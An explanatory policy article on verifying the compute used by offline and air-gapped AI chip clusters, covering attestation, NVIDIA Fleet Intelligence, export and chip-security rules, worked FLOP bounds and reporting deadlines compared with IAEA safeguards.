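# Compute reporting from offline and air-gapped AI clusters

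## Why compute reports assume a network connection

Compute reporting is a proposed way for outsiders to check how an organisation uses a large stock of AI chips. The organisation that runs the chips (the operator) gives an outside party (the verifier) signed records of what each chip was doing and when. The verifier could be a regulator, a treaty body or the chipmaker. Governments are interested because computing power is one of the few countable inputs to advanced AI. The chips are expensive, very few companies make them, and training a leading model occupies thousands of them for weeks or months.

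Most proposals have chips send reports over a network at regular intervals. This does not work for clusters holding classified or commercially sensitive work, some of which will never connect to an outside network. Their records have to stay on site until somebody carries them out or comes to collect them.

### What the reports are meant to measure

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP count the total operations performed, rather than the number a chip performs per second. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run.

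The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26. Developers calculate the totals themselves under all three laws, and the authorities mostly have to trust them. A compute report would give the authorities something to check those totals against.

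### Attestation and the nonce

Most schemes build on attestation, a statement about a device's identity and software that is signed with a key held in its hardware. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The chip computes cryptographic fingerprints (hashes) of its firmware and settings, then signs them together with the nonce using its private key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with known good values.

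Without the nonce, a number the verifier picks for each request, an operator could save a good answer from January and replay it in June, after changing the firmware. If the signed answer contains a number the verifier picked in June, the operator can't have saved it from January. This is awkward for a disconnected site, which has to receive a message before it can send a fresh answer.

A passed attestation gives the verifier good evidence that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but almost none about what the chip has computed. After a month, a chip used for weather forecasting and a chip used for an undeclared training run can return identical fingerprints, because neither job changes the firmware. Repeating the check every day only confirms that the firmware is still the same.

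A compute threshold applies to the total computation that thousands of chips perform over weeks, so proposals call for periodic reports, with each chip also recording something about its activity as it runs. In an influential early design, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit had chips occasionally save fingerprints of the model weights held in their memory, which inspectors would later check against the operator's account of its training runs.

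### Clusters with no live link

An offline cluster is a group of AI chips with no connection over which the verifier can ask a question and get an immediate answer. Such clusters already run advanced models. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, announced that it would run OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for researchers at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories. The laboratory later moved Venado to a classified network because weapons scientists cannot lawfully put their data on an open system, so the model has to run where the data is kept. The laboratories share that network, but it has no route to an outside regulator.

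Google sells an air-gapped version of its Google Distributed Cloud, meaning one with no network link to the outside. Customers can run Gemini models on it, and it never needs to connect to Google or the public internet. Google markets it to defence and intelligence agencies and to industries with strict rules on where data may go.

Air-gapped sites are the hardest case for a verifier. Some operators could accept a one-way outward link through a data diode, which has a transmitter on the inside and only a receiver on the outside. Others could connect occasionally, say for an hour a month. Which parts of the attestation exchange still work depends on the type of connection.

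| Type of offline cluster | Can the verifier's nonce get in? | Can records get out? |
|---|---|---|
| No link at all (air-gapped) | Only if a person carries it in | Only if a person carries them out |
| One-way link outwards | Not over the link | Yes, continuously |
| Occasional connection | Yes, while connected | Yes, while connected |

A one-way link can deliver records every minute, so the verifier sees activity promptly. However, the verifier cannot challenge the chips over the link and needs some other proof that a record is fresh.

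### The connected model in late 2026: Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to compute reporting in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, built for maintenance. NVIDIA announced it in 2025 as an opt-in service in which each GPU system (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing) shares its metrics with an external cloud service.

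The customer installs a small program, called the agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent monitors the GPUs' power draw, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory and error codes, along with the server's processors, disks, network, drivers and software containers. It is read-only and cannot change settings. By default, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration* guide, it exports health data every minute, takes an inventory every hour and attests every 24 hours.

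The attestation follows the pattern above, with NVIDIA as the verifier. The agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to an NVIDIA service. The service compares them with reference values produced when NVIDIA builds the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA notes that this works on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which the agent can still monitor. Venado's GPUs are Hopper chips.

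This process requires a network connection from the first step. According to NVIDIA's *Usage* guide, the agent must enrol by connecting to an NVIDIA address over the internet and exchanging one access token for another. It then stores the addresses it will use to send metrics and logs and to get nonces. A server that cannot reach the nonce address has no obvious way to get a fresh nonce through the standard service.

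The default settings also work poorly for clusters that connect only occasionally. Each export covers only the last minute of data, and the agent retries a failed export three times. A cluster that connects once a week would therefore seem to deliver only a minute of that week's metrics. The operator can widen the window, but the tool's makers clearly had short outages in mind.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, until then a maintenance tool, so that it could verify the identity and location of its products for export compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. It says the service monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small part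 of the millions it has sold.

NVIDIA did not give a start date for the requirement or explain how it would check location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It had also disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. However, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the check combines server telemetry with communications latency, the time a signal takes to reach the server and return. If that is right, an air-gapped server cannot be checked this way, because there is no signal to time.

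#### The file export

Fleet Intelligence does have an offline mode. The operator starts the agent with a command that specifies a folder, a duration and a format, and the agent writes its telemetry to that folder as plain-text CSV or JSON files. NVIDIA's example runs for five minutes.

Neither the usage guide nor the configuration guide mentions a signature on these files. As documented, an operator could change a utilisation figure from 98 to 3 in a text editor, and a verifier could not detect the change from the file alone. NVIDIA suggests writing output locally so that customers can see what the agent collects before they let it send anything, and that use doesn't need a signature. Compute reports would need at least a signature from a key that the operator does not control. Even then, the figures would show how busy a chip was but not what it was running.

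### What the rules ask of a disconnected site

The US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is mainly about remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) in remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. NVIDIA's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s (calculated from the chip's published speed, not stated in the rule).

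Unlike the FLOP thresholds in the EU and California, this threshold caps the capacity a data centre offers to certain customers, and it applies even if no training run takes place. The evidence is also different, since exporters must obtain information on the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough, the government presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. An isolated site could provide this information on paper. A truly air-gapped site sells no remote computing, so this control mostly doesn't apply to it, although the rule's separate licence requirements for countries such as Malaysia and Singapore still affect whether it can get the chips.

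A more relevant bill, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, to show whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Mondaq reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it with overwhelming support and that the Senate put a companion version in its annual defence bill. By 3 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but they had not yet released the text. The discussion below therefore uses the version that Huizenga (2026) offered in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

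That version defines a mechanism broadly. It would include location checks by ping, which time a chip's reply to a trusted server and which an air-gapped chip could never pass. It would also include periodic on-site audits and "periodic attestations" by a US-headquartered company that all the chips are accounted for. An attestation here is the company's own certified statement and involves no hardware key. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, reads the committee's March text as offering about four alternatives, from which Commerce would choose.

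An isolated site abroad could possibly use audits instead, if Commerce allowed it. The June text lets the department vary the mechanism by region and by party, but its requirements contain no separate procedure for a site without a connection. The department could also demand a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. Huizenga's text leaves it to the regulations to define how long a chip can go without reporting before that counts as a failure, which is what a disconnected operator most needs to know. The scheme does not cover chips inside the United States, so it would not apply to a machine like Venado.

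The bill also has a narrower purpose than compute reporting. An auditor can show that a chip has not moved to a forbidden country mostly by counting and locating hardware, but finding every chip in its rack does not show whether those chips trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

### Two intervals and a delay

The design of reports for an offline cluster has to distinguish three lengths of time. The measurement interval is the time between consecutive records made on the chip. The collection interval is the time between the verifier's collections of the stored records. The reporting delay is the time from an activity until the verifier has examined the record of it. On a connected system all three can be minutes, and people tend to treat them as a single "reporting frequency."

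A cluster's chips might write a record every hour, while an inspector collects the records every 30 days and the verifier needs five days to transport and examine them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 12:00 | Inspector collects the stored records |
| 2 March, 10:20 | An undeclared training job starts |
| 2 March, 11:00 | The chips write the first record that shows the job |
| 31 March, 12:00 | Inspector collects again |
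| 5 April, 12:00 | Verifier finishes examining the records |

The reporting delay for the start of that job is a little over 34 days. The worst case is an activity that begins just after one record, when the next record just misses a collection:

longest reporting delay = measurement interval + collection interval + time to transport and examine

The delay here is 35 days and one hour. Nearly all of it comes from the inspector's schedule, and making records every minute instead of every hour would save less than an hour.

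The measurement interval matters for a different reason, which is that activity between measurements can go unrecorded. The job that started on 2 March was on record from 11:00 that morning, so the verifier would eventually find it if the record survived intact. But suppose each record describes only the instant at which the chip writes it, and an operator runs a job from 14:05 to 14:50. The records at 14:00 and 15:00 both show an idle chip, so daily inspections would reveal no more about the job than monthly ones. More frequent inspections also wouldn't reveal activity on a chip whose recording software was off, or on a chip the verifier didn't know about.

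Stored records can also be deleted before an inspector reads them. According to NVIDIA, the Fleet Intelligence agent keeps its stored metrics and events for 24 hours by default, though the operator can set a longer period. At the default setting, an inspector who read the store on 31 March would find only the previous 24 hours of records. Those from the 2 March job would have been deleted four weeks earlier.

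## How much compute an offline period allows

Until someone examines the stored records, the verifier knows only what the chips could have done. That amount has a ceiling, because a chip can carry out only so many operations a second:

compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds offline

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a job achieves. The "98% busy" reading on a monitoring dashboard is different, and mostly shows that some program was running. A chip can be busy all day and still do only a quarter of the arithmetic it could, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

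The sums below are original arithmetic from published chip speeds. They do not come from a regulator.

### An example cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 FLOP per second. NVIDIA's H100 is close to this, with a published top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Shavit also used 10^15 FLOP per second per chip to calculate how many chips inspectors would need to sample.

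1. 10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second = 10^19 FLOP per second for the whole cluster.
2. 10^19 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^23 FLOP a day at full speed.
3. At 40% utilisation, which is only an illustrative assumption, the cluster does about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

At 40% of full speed, the cluster reaches the EU's 10^25 threshold in about 29 days and does about 3.1 × 10^25 in 90 days. At full speed, it reaches 10^25 in about 12 days and 7.8 × 10^25 in 90 days, which is still below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

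| H100-class chips | 10^25 FLOP at 40% | 10^25 FLOP at full speed | 10^26 FLOP at 40% | 10^26 FLOP at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 116 days | 7.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 12 days | 289 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 1.2 days | 29 days | 12 days |

A 1,000-chip cluster could stay dark for a whole quarter without reaching 10^25 in 16-bit arithmetic. A 100,000-chip cluster could get there over a weekend. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, did a similar sum for the biggest site of the time, and the rate in the title is per month. (GPT-4 is OpenAI's 2023 model.)

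The same totals are simpler in chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip available for one day. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 116,000 H100 chip-days at full speed, or 289,000 at 40%. In practice, it matters how the operator spreads the chip-days across chips and time, because chips training one model together have to keep exchanging results, which wastes some capacity. Shavit deliberately ignored this loss and assumed a training run could use every FLOP on every chip. The full-speed columns rest on the same assumption, so they overstate what a real run could do.

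### The same cluster with 2026 chips

The H100 is a 2022 design. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU, now in full production, at 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, four times the speed of the example chip. With 10,000 of them, the middle row of the table becomes:

| Rubin GPUs | 10^25 FLOP at 40% | 10^25 FLOP at full speed | 10^26 FLOP at 40% | 10^26 FLOP at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
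| 10,000 | 7.2 days | 2.9 days | 72 days | 29 days |

The H100 cluster could not reach 10^26 operations in 90 days offline, even at full speed, but the Rubin cluster could perform three times that many.

Even these figures are too low for a true upper bound, because chips run faster on shorter numbers. A number stored in 8 bits is less exact than one stored in 16, but the chip can process more of them each second. NVIDIA publishes separate training speeds for each format:

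| Format | Speed per Rubin GPU (FLOP per second) | 10,000 GPUs reach 10^25 | 10,000 GPUs reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 16 hours | 6.6 days |
| 4-bit | 35 × 10^15 | 8 hours | 3.3 days |

NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10^15 operations per second for running finished models. That "sparse" rating counts operations the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero, so it shouldn't be used to bound training compute.

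A FLOP threshold counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, and the operator picks the format. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, consider NVIDIA's older A100, whose 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak. If declared 16-bit work fills half of a period, hidden 8-bit work in the other half can match the machine's maximum 16-bit operation count for the whole period. The H100 has the same ratio, so the example cluster could hide 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 45 free days of a 90-day period.

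Weighting each operation by its number of bits, as the TPP measure in the US export rule does, would cancel this doubling on an H100 but only part of the increase on a Rubin GPU, whose 8-bit rating is 4.4 times its 16-bit rating.

An evader probably wouldn't get the whole speed-up from lower-precision numbers. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, NVIDIA engineers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that 8-bit matrix multiplications ran about 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit ones on a Blackwell chip, against a theoretical two. They also followed a month of training on 6,144 chips, which normally used a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers. When the team switched entirely to 16-bit for debugging, each chip's operations per second stayed roughly the same. This was one training run by a team that wasn't trying to maximise a FLOP count in secret, so the verifier should still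 base the upper bound on the fastest format the chip can train in. A best estimate for an ordinary training run can stay near the 16-bit figure.

### Peak speed for the bound, realistic speed for the estimate

If the verifier uses peak speed in the formula, the result is an upper limit on the compute the operator could have used. If the example cluster was offline for five days, it cannot have done 10^25 FLOP, because that would take nearly six days even in 8-bit arithmetic. The verifier can conclude this without seeing any records. If the verifier uses realistic utilisation instead, the result is a rough estimate of how much compute the cluster did if it spent the whole period training.

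Utilisation in practice is lower than most outsiders would expect. Pedersen and colleagues report that training on a group of large NVIDIA clusters averaged about 20% utilisation over two weeks, compared with the 35–50% considered healthy. Across 608 training jobs on H100s in August and September 2025, the mean was 25.1%, and the nine largest jobs, on 5,888 chips each, averaged 13.6%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, assumes 15–35% for pre-training (the long first phase of training, on huge amounts of text) and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The Information, citing someone who had seen an internal memo, reported that xAI was recently getting about 11% on around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs.

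So 40% is a generous figure for the example cluster. The cluster would need 58 days to reach 10^25 at 20%, and 105 days at xAI's reported 11%.

Using any of these averages in the bound would still be a mistake, because they describe operators who had no special reason to hurry, and some of the waste is easy to fix. Pedersen and colleagues report the case of a robotics team that had left a debugging setting on during a 256-chip run. Turning it off raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5. An operator trying to finish a secret run before the next inspection would look for problems like this.

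Operators can also honestly report utilisation figures that are badly wrong. In the same study, the reported figure for a 288-chip job was 54%, while hardware counters showed 26%. The training software had overcounted the model's operations, and the corrected figure was 18%.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They recommend that verifiers deliberately assume high utilisation when converting declared work into chip-time. Suppose the operator of the example cluster declares a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the verifier assumes 20% utilisation, the run accounts for 29 days of the cluster's time. If the operator actually achieved 40%, the run took half as long, and the cluster had two weeks free for a second run of the same size.

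The drawback is that honest operators who run their chips inefficiently will struggle to account for the chips' time. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice and offering operators technical help to reach it.

### How verified records shrink the bound

Once the verifier has checked records for part of the chip-time, the formula applies only to the remainder:

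unaccounted compute = (1 − share of chip-time explained) × chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds offline

The example cluster has 900,000 chip-days over 90 days. Suppose verified records explain 95% of them, and assume for now that the verifier has a sound way of deciding what counts as explained. In the remaining 45,000 chip-days, the operator could have done about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or about 3.9 × 10^24 at peak speed. Both are below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the records rule out a complete run above it, at least in 16-bit arithmetic. Without the records, the upper bound at peak speed was 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

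The unexplained 5% could still be enough compute to train PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. Shavit calculated that this would take about 29,600 H100-days at full speed.

The share of chip-time that records must account for depends heavily on the cluster. The next table gives the share needed to keep unexplained compute under 10^25 FLOP after 90 days, assuming the operator ran every unexplained chip-day at full speed.

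| Cluster and format | Most it could do in 90 days (FLOP) | Share of chip-time to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-class, 16-bit | 7.8 × 10^25 | 87.2% |
| 10,000 H100-class, 8-bit | 1.6 × 10^26 | 93.6% |
| 100,000 H100-class, 16-bit | 7.8 × 10^26 | 98.8% |
| 10,000 Rubin, 16-bit | 3.1 × 10^26 | 96.8% |
| 10,000 Rubin, 8-bit | 1.4 × 10^27 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 Rubin, 4-bit | 2.7 × 10^27 | 99.7% |

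Explaining 95% of chip-time is enough for the example cluster in either format. With the same number of Rubin GPUs, the unexplained 5% could provide 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP of 8-bit work, nearly seven times the threshold. An operator that upgrades its chips therefore has to keep much better records to give the verifier the same assurance.

Small gaps also add up. If the example cluster leaves 5% unexplained every quarter and the operator uses all of it at 16-bit peak speed to continue a single run, the total passes 10^25 during the third quarter. The verifier will miss this unless it carries the unexplained compute forward from one collection to the next.

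Tightening the bound with an electricity meter is difficult, even though every operation uses energy and an outsider can own the meter. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run declared work with as little energy as possible, let the verifier assume it used more, and use the difference for hidden work.

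Kimpson and colleagues measured how much work could be hidden from a perfect power meter on A100s. In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared format. A schedule built to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Under the strictest conditions, such as letting the verifier re-run declared work at the clock speed and voltage it had observed, the figure fell to 0.059. For the example cluster, that fraction would be about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days, though the A100 results may not carry over exactly. A power meter under the strictest conditions would limit hidden work about as well as records that account for 94% of chip-time.

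### What the bound leaves out

The formula starts with the number of chips, and the verifier may have that number wrong. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. The other 4.5 million include chips in China and at smaller known companies, so most of them need not be hidden. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten think hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

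Satellites can reportedly detect data centres above about 10 megawatts reliably. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, the size of the example cluster, but newer chips provide more compute for the same power. NVIDIA puts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, so a 10-megawatt site would hold about 4,000, with 1.6 times the example cluster's 16-bit speed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each, if it had the chips, and combine them through distributed training (training one model across several sites). One such cluster, running at peak speed for 90 days, could do 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times what the unexplained 5% of the example cluster allows at the same speed. This means 500 chips unknown to the verifier could do as much computation as the 5% gap allows. A verifier who already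 has records for 95% of the known chip-time may do better to look for missing chips than to account for the last few percent.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more optimistic about finding hidden chips. It recommends searching financial and purchasing records, because buying that many chips is hard to conceal in a market economy, and notes that inspecting even one site could expose the rest of a distributed run. It concedes that no single method would defeat a determined state. Baker and colleagues add that an operator could combine a little unexplained time on known chips with a little time on hidden ones. They suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the real limit.

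A threshold applies to all the computation that went into a model, but the formula covers only one cluster over one period, so it leaves out work done before the offline period began. If an operator brings in a model that has already used 9 × 10^25 FLOP elsewhere, the example cluster could take it past 10^26 in 12 days at full speed, compared with 116 days starting from nothing. The verifier therefore needs to know the starting total as well as the cluster's capacity, and the starting total is the developer's own figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distillation, where a developer trains a model on another model's answers, among the ways to get around a threshold.

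Reinforcement learning could account for much of a model's capability without crossing the 10^25 FLOP training threshold by itself. It achieves low utilisation, so it uses a lot of chip-time per FLOP. At 10% utilisation, which is within Epoch AI's range, the example cluster would do only 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning in an entire 90-day period.

Inference, which means running a finished model, doesn't count toward a training total, so an operator could use all 10,000 chips for inference all year, on cyberattacks or weapons research for instance, and stay at zero. A rule on that kind of use would need a different limit, perhaps in chip-days. Even that might miss small deployments, and Baker and colleagues say it isn't clear that a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

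## Choosing the longest acceptable reporting delay

If an offline cluster could reach a compute threshold in 29 days, a verifier who wants to stop a forbidden run has 29 days to find out about it and act. The collection interval uses up only part of that time. At a classified site, somebody has to check the records for secrets before carrying them out. The verifier then has to analyse them, and if they show a violation, somebody with the authority to stop the run has to do so. That gives a limit on the delay:

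collection interval + time to clear and carry the records + time to analyse them + time to respond ≤ time the cluster needs to reach the threshold

This inequality is original and does not come from a law or treaty. The closest published parallel is Gan's (2026) *Agreements Have a Clock*, which presents an economic model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. In the model, if the country that is behind secretly resumes work, the leader keeps its lead only if it can detect this and restart its own programme before the other country catches up. Gan also cites a 1989 US assessment of verification for START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment treated collecting information, judging how much any cheating mattered and preparing countermeasures in time as separate tasks.

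### The deadline for the example cluster

No published source gives the time these steps would take at an isolated AI cluster. Suppose it takes 5 days to clear and carry the records, 3 to analyse them and 7 to respond, for a total of 15 days. The example cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips reaches 10^25 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation, which leaves 14 days for the collection interval, so an inspector would have to visit at least every two weeks.

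At full speed, the cluster would pass the threshold in only 12 days, so no collection interval is short enough. Even if the inspector collected the records on the day the run started, the response would come about three days after the run passed the threshold.

The next table gives the longest collection interval for several clusters, after subtracting the same 15 days of handling.

| Cluster | 10^25 FLOP at 40% | 10^25 FLOP at full speed | 10^26 FLOP at 40% | 10^26 FLOP at full speed |
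|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-class | 274 days | 101 days | 7.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 10,000 H100-class | 14 days | none | 274 days | 101 days |
| 100,000 H100-class | none | none | 14 days | none |
| 10,000 Rubin | none | none | 57 days | 14 days |

A verifier who needs a guarantee against an operator rushing to beat the deadline has to use the full-speed columns and also allow for faster number formats. The 40% columns are already conservative for an operator with ordinary usage. At 20% utilisation, which is common, the example cluster could go 43 days between collections.

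The 100,000-chip cluster reaches 10^25 in 2.9 days at 40% utilisation. Handling takes 15 days, about five times as long, so even with daily inspections its reports could only reveal a violation afterwards. With that handling time, the largest H100 cluster that a verifier could stop in time has about 19,000 chips at 40% utilisation, or 7,700 at full speed. For Rubin GPUs, the limits are about 4,800 and 1,900. To prevent a run on a bigger cluster, a government would have to shorten the handling, put a live sensor on the site or shut the cluster down. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as the reliable fallback when monitoring leaves doubt.

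Seven days is also optimistic for an international response. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors verify compliance but mostly leave enforcement to states, chiefly by reporting to the UN Security Council. If an AI agreement worked the same way and the response took 30 days, the example cluster would have no workable collection interval even at 40%.

A lower threshold shortens the acceptable reporting delay, just as a bigger cluster does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those above 10^22. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster would reach the monitoring level in about 42 minutes and the ban in under three days. Their agreement would therefore give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first,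 and prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need almost two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP.

### Stopping a run or proving it happened

Some rules don't require the verifier to meet this deadline. The EU, California and New York laws attach duties to large training runs but do not ban them. To enforce these duties, the verifier needs proof that a run took place, and proof that arrives three months late can still support a fine. The records have to survive until someone collects them, show roughly how large the run was and withstand a challenge from the operator.

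If the rule bans a run or requires approval beforehand, late proof is much less useful. The verifier has to recognise the run while it is still small, when its records may look just like those of a permitted run. Shavit points out that evidence from before a run reaches the threshold doesn't incriminate the operator, who could have stopped there. Shavit therefore claims only that the scheme will detect runs of at least twice the threshold, with high probability and within a set number of days after they end (30 in the worked figures).

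To catch runs earlier, Shavit suggests lowering the target to a fraction of the real threshold and sampling chips on a rolling basis. Suppose the real threshold is 10^25 and the verifier sets the target at 10^24:

1. The scheme now covers any run that reaches 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which takes the example cluster about 6 days at 40% utilisation.
2. The run needs another 23 days to reach 10^25.
3. Handling takes 15 of those days, which leaves 8 for the collection interval.

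The price is that inspectors have to examine more chips, and many of the runs they find will be legal.

A government could recover the full 14 days by requiring operators to declare every large job before it starts. The 14-day figure depends on a rule like this, because an undeclared job would then break the rules from its first record, whatever its size.

A power meter could give an earlier warning than the stored records. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated data centres whose operators had declared only inference, and looked for the regular rise and fall in power that comes from repeated training steps. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method caught at least 96% of runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the work per step succeeded. The strongest form of this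 hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still caught at least 87% of those runs.

If a verifier got that alarm after one day and took seven more to stop the run, the example cluster could do at most 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the 10^25 threshold. A 100,000-chip cluster would exceed the threshold during the seven-day response alone. The method also can't distinguish a secret run from a permitted one at a site that openly trains models, and it has only worked in simulation so far.

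The site would also have to accept a live power meter. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues warn that power readings taken from a single GPU 1,000 times a second can leak the data it is processing. They consider aggregated readings much safer, and Kimpson and colleagues' method needs only two readings a second for the whole facility.

Reports that arrive too late to stop a run can still deter one, if the operator expects to lose more from being caught than it would gain from the model. Gan calculates that, with illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make secret development not worth trying. A country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By the same formula, cutting that success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. A government that can tolerate an occasional violation can therefore accept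 far less frequent collections than one that cannot tolerate any.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons, has had to set similar deadlines. It starts from a "significant quantity", which IAEA (2022), the agency's glossary of inspection terms, defines as roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can no longer be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope.

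The agency then estimates the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. It assumes the state has already built the necessary plants, practised with dummy parts and finished the rest of the device. The estimate leaves out the time to move the material to the plant and to assemble the weapon.

The IAEA bases its "timeliness goals" for detection on the conversion times. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, traces the agency's detection goals to 1977, when an expert advisory group proposed figures as provisional guidelines. The last column below gives the standard goals as of 2005.

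| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in oxides and other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran thinks that 7–10 days is a reasonable estimate of the conversion time for metal. He works out from shipping dates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The one-month timeliness goal puzzles him because it is longer than the conversion time but too short for diplomacy. He doubts that a month is enough even for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the Security Council. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member countries made inspections less frequent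 than the goals called for.

The IAEA's goals for its most dangerous materials would therefore fail the inequality above, since the interval between inspections can by itself exceed the time a state with everything ready needs to finish. The goals mostly create a risk of being caught soon afterwards, and the IAEA describes deterrence through early detection as part of the purpose of inspections.

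The IAEA also separates "abrupt" diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from "protracted" diversion, in which it takes small amounts over a longer accounting period. Offline clusters similarly need frequent collections to catch a run done all at once, and the running total of unexplained compute to catch one spread over several quarters.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

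In this comparison, the compute threshold corresponds to the significant quantity, and the time to reach it corresponds to the conversion time. Conversion times barely change, and the figures Cochran discussed in 2005 are the same as those in the 2022 glossary, but the time to reach a compute threshold falls as chips get faster. Replacing the example cluster's H100s with the same number of Rubin GPUs cuts its time to 10^25 from 29 days to 7, so a collection interval chosen for the H100s would be too long after the upgrade.

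Gan's model shows the same problem on a larger scale. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so the time a secret programme needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A response standard fixed at the start fails even though neither country's models have improved. These numbers come from a scenario in which compute doubles every six months, so they are not forecasts. But any agreement that sets a collection interval in days needs a way to shorten it as the hardware improves.

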